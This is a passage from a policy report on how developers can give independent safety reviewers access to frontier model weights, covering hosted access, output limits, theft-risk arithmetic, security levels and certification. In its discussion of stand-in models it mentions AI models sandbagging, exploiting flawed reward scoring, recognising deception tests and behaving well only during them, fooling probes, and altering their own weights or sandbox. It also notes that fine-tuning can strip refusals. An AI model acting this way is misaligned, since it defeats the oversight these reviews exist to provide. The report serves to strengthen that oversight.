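Most of the useful experiments need little outgoing data:

| Task | What the reviewer sends | What comes back | Effect of the filter |
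|---|---|---|---|
| Using a probe | The probe and a set of texts | One score for each text | Slight |
| Training a probe | Labelled texts | The probe and its accuracy | Slight |
| Steering | Directions, strengths and test prompts | Replies or rates of bad behaviour | Slight |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples and a scoring method | Scores before and after | Slight, if the altered model stays on the server |
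| Searching for inputs with gradients | A description of the target behaviour | The inputs found | Slight, if the search runs on the server |
| Studying features with a sparse autoencoder | The texts to examine | Sample texts for each feature | Moderate, because the tool is too large to take away |
| Exploring raw activations | New code after every result | Large tables of numbers | Severe |

Fine-tuning, which did well in the published experiments, is also one of the easiest techniques to host. The reviewer sends in a small set of examples and gets back only the change in accuracy, which fits in a few bytes. The reviewer doesn't need the altered weights. The developer has to set aside a separate copy of the model and enough chips to train it.

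Steering also works well if reviewers can supply their own directions. A direction for a layer 16,384 numbers wide takes up about 33 kilobytes, so a reviewer can send in hundreds of random directions for comparison. None of this counts towards a limit on outgoing data.

Reviewers would need more help from the developer with the sparse autoencoder. One with 65,536 features for that layer contains about 2.1 billion numbers, or 4.3 gigabytes, so reviewers would have to train and keep it on the server and read short lists of the texts that activate each feature. Researchers usually interpret features this way anyway, so reviewers would lose little if the server had good tools for browsing them.

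These restrictions hinder open-ended exploration most, and the delay between experiments may hinder it more than the byte limit does. A reviewer who gets a strange probe score, like the ones that double negatives caused in the sandbagging game, wants to look at individual words, then try another layer, then rewrite the texts. If the developer takes a day to approve each new piece of code, a review of 20 business days allows about 20 such steps, which a researcher working directly with the model might take in an afternoon.

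The developer could instead approve a set of operations and a byte budget at the start, and let reviewers combine the operations freely. Intervention graphs suit this, since software can check each one against the approved set. The developer would still need the byte budget, because approved operations can copy weights.

Reviewers would still leave without the raw activations, so they couldn't reanalyse them if the developer later disputed a finding. But they could keep the experiments, since nnsight stores each one as a small file. Anyone with access could rerun them as long as the developer kept the checkpoint and a server to run it.

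## When can reviewers be given a copy of the weights?

With hosted access, the developer decides which operations a reviewer may run, how much data the reviewer receives and how long the checkpoint stays available. A reviewer with a copy of the weights decides these things instead, but the developer can't be sure of getting the copy back. For a leading closed model, that risk is hard to justify until someone publishes the weights of a similarly capable model, which in 2026 has taken roughly four to seven months.

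### What a copy gives and what it costs

A copy of the weights is most useful for open-ended exploration, the kind of work that hosted access supports worst. The reviewer can use any software without waiting for the developer to inspect the code, and the developer can't see which tests the reviewer runs. The reviewer can also repeat a disputed experiment years later, even if the developer has deleted the checkpoint or gone out of business.

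The number of experiments is unlimited only if the reviewer has enough chips. At one byte per weight, a trillion-parameter model nearly fills the memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. Fine-tuning every weight typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the training program also stores gradients and running averages:

(10¹² × 16 bytes) ÷ (141 × 10⁹ bytes per chip) ≈ 114 chips

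Some methods train only a small set of added weights, which takes far fewer chips than training the whole model. Even so, a small non-profit would probably have to rent machines from a cloud company, whose staff could then also access the copy of the weights.

The developer can't recall a copy, and each one gives thieves another place to attack for as long as it exists. Suppose that each holder has a 2% chance of losing its copy in any year. One holder then has about a 6% chance of losing it within three years. With ten holders, the chance that at least one loses it is:

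1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

The 2% is only an assumption, but the calculation shows the drawback of keeping the weights so that experiments can be repeated years later, since the reviewer has to guard the file all that time. As a compromise, the reviewer could keep the file encrypted between reviews while a third party holds the key. A thief would then have to steal from both of them, and the developer couldn't prevent a repeat of the experiments by deleting its own copy.

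### Weights that are public or soon will be

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can download and review them, and they no longer need protection from theft. Before then, the developer has to decide whether to give reviewers a copy. In a report required by a 2023 executive order, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes staged releases, in which vetted researchers could receive the weights before the public does.

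If the developer has firmly decided to publish the weights, a theft from a reviewer makes them available a few weeks early and does little other harm. But if the review is supposed to help the developer decide whether to publish, a leak would remove that choice, so the developer has to protect the reviewer's copy as carefully as it would protect a closed model.

### The weights at Los Alamos

OpenAI has put the weights of a closed model in a government laboratory, though for research rather than a safety review. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025), the company said it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos shares the machine with Livermore and Sandia, the other two main US nuclear weapons laboratories.

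Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases. Carrying the weights by hand meant that nobody could intercept them on a network. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, and Los Alamos later moved the supercomputer, Venado, to a classified network. Vox dates that move to August, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that it had happened "earlier this year".

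Scientists there use o3 for work such as studying how plutonium ages. According to Vox, they type questions to it from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. The announcements don't say whether anyone at the laboratories may open the weight files or alter the model. One of the listed uses, "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats", is a research topic for the laboratories and doesn't describe a check on o3. In a separate, earlier project, OpenAI and Los Alamos assessed whether OpenAI's models could help someone create biological weapons.

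Vox reports that moving Venado onto the secure network cut off a number of scientific projects. A safety reviewer without a security clearance would presumably lose access too, and a reviewer with one might be unable to publish the details.

OpenAI's later offers to the national laboratories rely mostly on ordinary remote access. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) promises $4 million of access to its coding tool Codex for about 2,000 researchers, along with API credits and early access to selected models. It mentions Venado as past work and announces no further installation of weights. Los Alamos is getting two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, one of which is for less classified research, according to Vox. NNSA, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, expects them to be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028, and its announcement doesn't mention OpenAI (NNSA,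 2026).

The case shows that a developer will let weights leave its own machines if the host already guards nuclear secrets and has a supercomputer to run the model. Very few reviewers meet both conditions. Government testing bodies could probably get space in such a facility more easily than non-profits could, so they are the most plausible recipients of a current model's weights.

But a government with a copy could use it for purposes other than the review, and the developer might never find out. OpenAI's agreement provides for "careful and selective review of use cases" by OpenAI researchers with security clearances. OpenAI doesn't say what it could do if a laboratory ignored the researchers' advice.

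### A private reviewer under contract

The nearest precedent for giving private reviewers a copy of the weights is Meta's LLaMA model, which leaked weeks after Meta shared it with approved researchers in 2023. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no white-box pilot on a closed model, and therefore of no released copy. The reported terms of the later arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI don't include giving reviewers a copy either.

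A contract can make the reviewer liable for a leak, though a non-profit could hardly cover the loss of a frontier model. If the reviewer is abroad, export rules may also require a licence to share the weights.

The developer could mark each reviewer's copy by making tiny changes to the weights, so that it could trace a leaked file to its source. That might deter a dishonest reviewer, but it wouldn't deter a thief who broke in, and further training might weaken the mark. Marking a copy would also change its hash, so the reviewer could no longer confirm that it matched the model on sale just by comparing hashes.

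Unlike a government, a private reviewer has no army or intelligence service that might want the model, but it usually has weaker security and less money. For most private reviews, hosted access to the real model plus a copy of a less valuable one seems better than a copy of the real model.

### Stand-ins

A stand-in is a model that a reviewer studies in place of the one in question. It may be older, smaller or specially trained, and its weights are either public or low enough in value that the developer can risk sharing them. Many of the experiments on reviewing methods used stand-ins, including the Llama models with planted behaviours and the small Gemma models on which Anthropic's AI agents tried out safety training.

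Findings about one model are most likely to apply to another when they depend on something that nearly all language models share. For example, fine-tuning removed refusals from Meta's Llama 2 and, in a 2023 experiment that NTIA cites, from OpenAI's GPT-4. A reviewer should expect it to work on the next model too unless the developer shows otherwise.

A method's failure on a stand-in is also a useful warning. In the sandbagging game, double negatives set off the deception probes in one honest model, so reviewers should check for this error before trusting such a probe on a frontier model. Success on a stand-in is weaker evidence, because a probe that works on a small model may fail on a larger one that represents deception differently, or on one whose developer trained it to fool probes.

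Stand-ins are least useful when the finding depends on an ability they lack. Suppose a training method makes a 2-billion-parameter model deceive less. The same method might teach a much more capable model to recognise deception tests and behave well only during them. The small model can't reveal this problem if it can't recognise the tests. Reviewers can look for the problem by trying the method on models of several sizes, but the trend could still change at the size that matters.

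When reviewers want to know whether the developer's own model contains a backdoor, testing a stand-in shows only how often their method finds the backdoors planted in it. That detection rate applies to the real model only if any backdoor it has resembles the planted ones.

A smaller model from the same developer may be the most informative stand-in. If the developer trained both models on the same data with the same flawed scoring, and the smaller one learned to exploit the flaw, the larger one may well have done so too. The developer would still have to protect the smaller model, because a thief could learn a lot from it about the larger model's architecture.

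Reviewers can also use a stand-in to prepare for hosted access. They explore on the stand-in, decide which experiments are worth running, and then run those on the real model on the developer's machines. This avoids much of the delay of exploring through hosted access. The two models' layers won't match exactly, so reviewers would have to train new probes on the real model, but they can reuse the texts and most of the code. If the first few results differ between the two models, reviewers know not to rely on the stand-in for the rest.

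### Once comparable weights are public

How much a thief gains from a stolen copy depends on what the thief could have downloaded for free. NTIA calls this difference marginal risk. It defines the marginal risk of public weights as the risk they add beyond that from closed models and other existing technology, and it advises comparing future releases with weights that are already public. A developer can apply the same test to a reviewer's copy:

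expected added harm = chance of theft × (harm possible with the stolen model − harm possible with the best public weights)

The comparison should assume that the thief strips the safeguards from both models.

Several groups have measured how far public weights trail closed ones:

- The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index of ability. The difference is 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
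- In hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the UK institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

Epoch AI's general figure of four months may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that the private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the open models, and those companies may serve degraded versions. Nearly doubling the general figure would give a little under eight months, close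 to the top of the range for hacking.

If the gap stays constant, a thief's lead over the public is the gap minus the model's age at the time of the theft:

| When the theft happens | Lead with a four-month gap | Lead with a seven-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| One month before release | 5 months | 8 months |
| On the day of release | 4 months | 7 months |
| Four months after release | None | 3 months |
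| Seven months after release | None | None |

The stakes are therefore highest for reviews before release. On these figures, someone who stole a copy given to reviewers seven months after release would gain little that isn't already public. Even the 45% chance of a leak among ten holders would then add little danger for the public.

However, an average score can hide a gap in the ability that matters. A developer of open models may leave dangerous biology out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend. Its model could then match a closed one on a general index while knowing much less about pathogens, and stealing the closed model would still give a thief something new. The closed model's developer should therefore compare the models on each dangerous ability separately, and wait until open models have caught up on all of them before giving reviewers a copy. It also can't set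 a date in advance, because the companies that publish strong weights could stop.

NTIA warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. The warning applies less to a reviewer's copy, because the developer isn't distributing it to the public. But theft of that copy could still do some harm even once public models are equally capable. A thief could use gradients from the stolen weights to search for jailbreaks, some of which might work on the developer's newer models if those are closely related to the stolen one. The theft could also reduce the developer's sales and expose its architecture, but these are commercial reasons for refusing a copy and have little to do with public safety.

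A review this late can't influence the model's release, and the developer may already have replaced the model, but reviewers can still check published research. For instance, once public models match Claude Opus 4.8 on every dangerous ability, Anthropic could give a reviewer the two unreleased checkpoints needed to check the boldest claim in its study of automated safety research. One of them had missed most of its alignment training, but that adds little to the danger of theft, because a thief could cheaply remove such training from the released model.

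## Which security level must a reviewer's environment reach?

A reviewer who holds a full copy of a model needs at least the security level that the developer needs for the same model. A thief who knows of both copies will try for the easier one, and if that is the reviewer's, the developer's stronger defences no longer protect the model. The reviewer has to guard a copy of a current model for as long as its theft could do harm.

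This argument for parity mostly works for a released copy of the weights, but not for reviewers who never hold them. Requiring those reviewers to reach the same security level would exclude most of them and add little security.

### How far the parity argument holds

The argument assumes that both copies are worth the same to a thief. This is usually true if the reviewer has the current model, since safeguards are easy to remove from either copy. An old model or a stand-in is worth less. The developer's site also holds training code, research results and perhaps the next model, so some thieves would attack the developer even if the reviewer's copy were easier to steal. A reviewer with slightly weaker security might therefore face no more risk than the developer. Relying on this would be unwise, because a thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need anything else from the developer's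 site.

The thief also has to know that the reviewer has a copy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how the organisation hides even lesser kinds of access. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see what the model writes. METR also warns staff against confirming that it lacks access to something, because people could then draw conclusions from a refusal to answer.

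Reviewers can't keep their access secret for long. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced who their embedded reviewers are, and readers can't interpret a reviewer's findings without knowing what access it had. SecureBio, for example, discloses in its public reports which configurations of a model it tested and for how long. A reviewer could delete its copy before publishing, but attackers may act before then. METR (2026) reports that in May 2026 someone tipped it off that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models.

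Parity also requires someone to decide whether the reviewer should match the security level the developer claims, the level it has reached, or the level its model needs. A developer might claim SL3, have reached only SL2, and own a model that needs SL4. Lisa Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3, which suggests that such gaps are common. Matching the level reached would leave two poorly protected copies, while matching the level claimed would hold the reviewer to a standard that the developer itself doesn't meet. The level the model needs is the better target for both the developer and the reviewer, because a theft does the same harm wherever it happens. A developer that hasn't reached that level has a good reason not to make more copies, but not to refuse other kinds of review.

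Some of the measures may be easier for a reviewer to implement than for a developer. A company that serves millions of customers has to connect its machines to the outside world, while a reviewer running experiments on one model could keep its own machines offline. A few offline machines in a guarded room might therefore reach SL3 with fewer measures than a large data centre. But guards, vetting and round-the-clock monitoring are expensive even for one room, and a small organisation has less money for them.

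### What extra copies do to the total risk

The following figures are invented, because nobody has published real ones. Suppose that the developer has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a year, and that three reviewers each hold a copy and have a 10% chance of losing it. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − 0.95 × 0.9³ ≈ 31%

If the three reviewers use hosted access instead, and each adds a 0.5% chance of theft, the total is:

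1 − 0.95 × 0.995³ ≈ 6.4%

Most of the difference comes from assuming 0.5% instead of 10%. The lower figure is plausible only if the developer limits outgoing data well enough that a thief with a reviewer's login can't copy the model.

Even if all three other copy-holders match the developer's security, so that each has a 5% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft among the four is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. To keep the total at 6%, each of the three would have to cut its own chance to about 0.35%, a fourteenth of the developer's.

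In practice the risks aren't independent. The three reviewers might rent machines from the same cloud company or use the same faulty software. Suppose they share one flaw, which attackers have a 5% chance of exploiting in a given year, and the rest of each reviewer's 10% annual risk is independent. The chance that at least one copy leaks that year then falls to about 19%, because the reviewers tend to lose their copies in the same years. Losing three copies at once is little worse than losing one, because one leaked copy does nearly all the harm.

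| Arrangement (illustrative) | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Developer alone | 5% |
| With three hosted reviewers at 0.5% each | 6.4% |
| With three copy-holders at 5% each | 19% |
| With three copy-holders at 10% each, all risks independent | 31% |
| Same, with one flaw shared by the three reviewers | 23% |
| Same, with every risk overlapping completely | 10% |

These calculations treat theft like bad weather, which strikes each site at its own fixed rate. A thief chooses where to strike. Suppose that ten groups try to steal the model each year, and that each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success against the developer and a 3% chance against a reviewer. If there is no reviewer with a copy, all ten attack the developer:

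1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 5%

If one reviewer gets a copy and all ten groups switch to it:

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

So one weak copy-holder can do nearly as much damage as three did in the earlier example. A reviewer's past security record may also be misleading, because fewer people had reason to attack the reviewer before it held weights.

In this version, though, parity is enough to prevent any added risk. If an attempt against the reviewer also has a 0.5% chance of success, the ten groups gain nothing by switching and the total stays at 5%. The risk from an equally secure copy therefore depends on whether it diverts existing attackers or gives them another chance. Criminals with one team and a limited budget may have to choose a target. The strongest states don't have to choose, since RAND thinks they can each run more than 100 serious operations a year. Against states, a developer should treat parity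 as the minimum and keep the number of copies very small.

### What a hosted reviewer has to protect

Under hosted access, the reviewer's machines hold logins, test questions and results. Someone who breaks in can do whatever the reviewer's account can do, so the security the reviewer needs depends on what the developer lets that account do. If the account can only fetch probe scores, and the developer caps the total amount of data it can receive, breaking into the reviewer's machines gets a thief no closer to a full copy of the weights. If the account can download unlimited activations, the thief may be able to reconstruct the weights, so the machines need almost as much protection as if they held a copy.

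The enclave that Trask and colleagues tested is also meant to keep the model contained. They write that if a model tried to change its weights or its sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the system would stop at once. Attestation only at start-up wouldn't catch such a change, so the enclave would have to keep checking as it ran. *Attestable Audits* also requires that nothing from one session remain for the next, which would help with leftover access.

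Securing accounts matters more here than guarding rooms. Hurel and colleagues recommend protecting against stolen logins with multifactor authentication, hardware security keys and accounts that have only the permissions they need. METR already requires FIDO2, a sign-in standard designed to resist fake login pages, and limits most services to devices it has approved.

These measures protect people's logins better than they protect programs' logins. A program usually signs in with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. A developer can make a stolen key much less useful by accepting it only from the reviewer's network, limiting what it can do, and replacing it often.

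A thief with a reviewer's key could also misuse the model without stealing it. SecureBio asks for versions without safety filters or safety training so that it can measure what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and a criminal would want the same versions. An egress limit doesn't help much against this misuse, because a short answer can be dangerous. The developer has to notice the misuse and cut off the account quickly.

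### What stays in an on-site reviewer's office

A reviewer who works on the developer's premises and leaves the equipment there takes away only notes and findings. The developer's building needs the security level required for the model, but the reviewer's office doesn't need to meet any security level for weights.

A reviewer's environment needs to keep notes private. METR sorts its data into four categories by sensitivity. Keys to unreleased models, and the text those models produce, belong in the second most sensitive. The most sensitive covers architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents, the kinds of things an on-site reviewer learns. METR doesn't list weights as an example in any category.

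### What reviewers have now

METR has published an unusually detailed account of its security. Besides using codenames and sign-in rules, it checks the backgrounds of new staff, restricts which programs can run on its computers, and collects logs centrally and scans them for suspicious activity. In training, new staff practise deflecting sensitive questions.

METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) is an outside auditor's report on the platform where the organisation, then about 30 people, runs its tests. A Type 1 audit judges whether controls are well designed on a particular date, here 1 August 2025, but doesn't test whether staff follow them over time. The audit excluded developers' sandboxes and Amazon's cloud service, which hosts the platform and is responsible for its physical security.

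In March 2026 an attacker stole an API key through a machine outside METR's own infrastructure. A researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented server, using an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently disabled its login check. The attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key and received it. Over the next three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR didn't notice the heavy use sooner partly because its evaluations often use a lot of credits, and partly because the developer had provided them free, so METR received no bill that could have alerted it.

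The key worked only with public models, and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive. But three weeks is long enough to copy a one-terabyte model over an ordinary connection:

10¹² bytes ÷ 1,814,400 seconds ≈ 0.55 megabytes per second

During the May campaign, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made a database readable from outside. The database was supposed to contain no sensitive model data, but METR had accidentally put some there. The attackers probed the viewer, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. An independent researcher found and reported it. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information through either the campaign or the bug, and calls both incidents near misses.

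METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and set up monitoring for unusual use of API keys, so its defences are probably better than the February account suggests. It also deserves credit for publishing the incidents, since other reviewers may have had similar ones without saying so.

METR doesn't claim to meet any RAND level. Comparing its published measures with the main items on RAND's lists gives a rough idea of the gap:

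| Level | Main measures | What METR describes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Updates, multifactor authentication, access controls, training | All of these |
| SL2 | Weights only on guarded servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews | Regular advice from outside experts and at least yearly testing; servers guarded by Amazon; nothing about weights |
| SL3 | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by more than one person, insider-threat programme | A second person approves software changes; background checks and separate teams limit what each insider can see; no full insider-threat programme |
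| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing | None of these |

On this evidence, METR's published practice covers the basics of SL1, part of SL2 and a few pieces of SL3. It may have measures it doesn't publish. METR built these systems to protect logins and documents and hasn't said it wants to store weights, so the gap isn't a failing. But the gap does show how much would have to change before a developer could sensibly send METR a copy of a current model.

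According to the February account, METR's system automatically escalates an alert that nobody has resolved within 12 hours. That may be fine for an unusual login, but at one gigabit a second, a thief could copy a terabyte of weights in a little over two hours.

Existing standards for reviewers don't close this gap. SecureBio helped write and has adopted AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. SecureBio's examples from the standard cover access, conflicts of interest, independent analysis, openness about methods and the protection of sensitive information, which here means deciding what to leave out of a public report. None of these examples sets a level of security against theft.

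Hurel and colleagues come closer. For each of seven risks they list technical, procedural and contractual controls, and say who should be responsible. The developer alone is responsible for all seven sets of technical controls and one set of procedures. Developers and evaluators share the other 13. No control belongs to evaluators alone, although the paper's summary says that responsibility goes to "developers, evaluators or both". The controls that would most affect a reviewer's own environment are:

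- policies for storing, sending and keeping transcripts securely
- security screening and training for staff
- rules for destroying data when the review ends
- a duty to report breaches
- a mandatory assessment of the evaluator's "security posture" before it gets access

The paper doesn't say what result an evaluator needs in that assessment. It recommends that developers and evaluators write a joint security standard, and says no shared international standard existed in May 2026. Its division of labour suits hosted access, where the developer runs the machines. A reviewer with a released copy would have to carry out most of the technical controls itself, and the list doesn't cover that case.

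### Would high requirements exclude nearly everyone?

If developers demanded SL3 for every kind of review, very few independent groups would probably qualify. Even METR, one of the better-funded groups, hired a security lead only after the incidents of 2026. A university lab with two researchers and a few students could not realistically run an insider-threat programme. Strict vetting would also exclude people for reasons unrelated to their honesty, such as having foreign colleagues or a second job.

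The loss would affect the quality of reviews as well as their number. If only three or four organisations can examine a model, they may all use similar methods and miss the same faults. They would also have more to lose by offending a developer that provides much of their access. Hurel and colleagues cite a warning that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research".

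The high requirement should apply only to copies of the weights that reviewers hold themselves. Reviewers can run most experiments through a hosted service, so a lab that could never reach SL3 can still fine-tune the model or test a probe on the developer's machines. A developer can also check a lab's accounts and laptops far more easily than it can check a secure building.

That answer depends on the developer offering hosted access, which hardly exists yet for closed models. A rule against copies in environments below SL3 excludes almost nobody if reviewers can use hosted access, but otherwise it rules out most independent work on the internals. Developers that want strict rules for copies should therefore have to provide a hosted alternative.

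### Can a developer use security as an excuse?

A developer that fears an embarrassing finding could say that the reviewer's security isn't good enough. Outsiders would find this hard to disprove, because the developer could also say that explaining the problem would help attackers. The wording developers use would allow this. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes how member firms carry out "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose" assessments "where appropriate", and the developer normally decides what is appropriate.

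That wording is innocent, and the worry about security is real. METR's incidents show that hackers do attack reviewers and that reviewers make mistakes. Hurel and colleagues, whose taskforce included people from both sides, say that developers restrict access because of security concerns and that evaluators can't get the information they need. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

A developer has a strong security case for refusing to send out a copy of its best model, even if the reviewer is as secure as the developer. The case for also refusing hosted and on-site access is much weaker, since neither leaves weights in the reviewer's office. If the developer demands more security from reviewers than from contractors with similar access, theft probably isn't its only concern.

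Developers could make their refusals more credible by publishing in advance what a reviewer needs for each kind of access. A developer would then have to give a specific written reason for refusing a reviewer that met the requirements. If the reason were too sensitive to publish, an independent body could read it. Reviewers would have to accept that a developer may turn them down if they fall short. A developer could still set unreasonably high requirements, so it shouldn't be the only one to decide what they are or who has met them.

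### Who could certify a reviewer?

Nobody currently certifies organisations against RAND's levels. Developers could assess each reviewer themselves, and they know best what an attacker could do with a given kind of access. But they have an interest in the result, and a reviewer that works with four developers would have to pass four different assessments.

SOC 2 reports are the easiest place to start because commercial auditors already issue them. A Type 2 report, which tests whether controls worked over a period of months, would provide more evidence than METR's Type 1 report. But SOC 2 is a general framework for companies that handle other people's data, and the audited organisation describes its own system and chooses its boundaries. An auditor would also need a list of requirements specific to weights, and would have to examine any machine from which staff could reach them.

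SL3 and SL4 also require an assessor who can judge whether a system would withstand organised criminals or a state. Few accountants can do that. National security agencies can, but they might be reluctant to approve a reviewer from another country. A reviewer that depends on a government's approval may also hesitate to criticise that government's use of AI. A specialist security company could carry out the tests under rules set by a public body, which would at least keep any one organisation from controlling the whole process.

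Governments could agree on common rules so that reviewers don't need a separate certificate for each country. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) already addresses third-party evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The network specialises in measuring what AI can do, so security agencies would have to write most of the security requirements. Hurel and colleagues also want national frameworks to be compatible, so that evaluators who work across borders don't face contradictory rules.

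For hosted access, part of the certificate could cover the machine instead of the organisation. *Attestable Audits* proposes an attestation that includes hashes of both the weights and the code, so anyone could check that an approved program was running on the right model. This wouldn't show that the reviewer keeps its logins secure, but it would leave less for a human assessor to check.

A security certificate can become inaccurate within months. METR's auditor signed its report in December 2025, and the API key theft happened three months later. A certificate to hold a copy of the weights should therefore require surprise tests and lapse if the reviewer changes the system.

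### Who should pay?

METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that the organisation had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. If five additional security staff cost $400,000 each per year, METR could probably afford the $2 million annual total, though the commitments may have to last several years. A secure building and enough chips to run the model would cost more. A small university group might be unable to afford even one of those salaries.

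Hosted access costs less overall because reviewers share a facility. Five reviewers with their own copies of the weights would need five secure sites, but all five could use one hosted system at the developer, which has to secure its weights anyway. It therefore makes sense for the developer to pay for the hosted system. The developer already chooses how much access to give, and it would have less reason to keep the cost down if reviewers had to pay.

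Reviewers should be more careful about accepting money for their own staff and offices. SecureBio charges companies for some assessments to cover its costs, discloses the payments, and never accepts funding that depends on the results. That is better than hidden payment, but a developer can still decline to hire the reviewer again. A common fund would be safer for expensive security work. Developers could pay into it according to their revenue, and an independent board could distribute the money, so no company could withdraw a reviewer's funding after a bad report. Governments could pay for certification in the same way, especially if they require the reviews.

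A developer that insists on a released copy when hosted access would be enough should pay for the extra security. The case for charging the reviewer or its funders is stronger if the reviewer insists on the copy.

### The level for each arrangement

The security levels for released copies start from those Google DeepMind and Anthropic recommend for developers. Neither company says what level a reviewer with a copy would need, so extending them to reviewers is an inference from the parity argument. For models that reach the first thresholds for hacking or weapons, SL3 is a better minimum than Google DeepMind's SL2, because SL2 isn't meant to stop dishonest insiders and the developer can't supervise a reviewer's staff.

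The levels below apply to the reviewer's own site. Under hosted and on-site access, the developer's machines still need the full security level required for the model.

| Arrangement | Access depth | Stakes of the model | Level needed at the reviewer's site | Sourced or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released copy | Full | Public models match it on every dangerous ability | SL1 or SL2, mostly for commercial reasons | Inferred |
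| Released copy | Full | Reaches first thresholds for hacking or weapons | SL3 | Google DeepMind's SL2 is sourced; raising it to SL3 is inferred |
| Released copy | Full | Greatly accelerates AI research | SL3 | Developer's level sourced from Google DeepMind; parity inferred |
| Released copy | Full | Could automate AI research or replace rare weapons experts | SL4 | Developer's level sourced from Anthropic, and from Google DeepMind for AI research; parity inferred |
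| Hosted | Queries with the usual safeguards | Any | SL1 | Inferred |
| Hosted | Queries without safeguards | Dangerous if misused | SL2, with hardware security keys and accounts that expire | Account controls sourced from Hurel and colleagues; level inferred |
| Hosted | Activations, steering and fine-tuning, with a cap on total output | Dangerous if stolen or misused | SL2, with the same account controls | Account controls sourced from Hurel and colleagues; level inferred |
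| Hosted | Activations, steering and fine-tuning, without a cap | Dangerous if stolen | Same as for a released copy | Inferred |
| On-site | Any, if the equipment stays there | Any | None for weights; about SL2 for confidential notes | Inferred |
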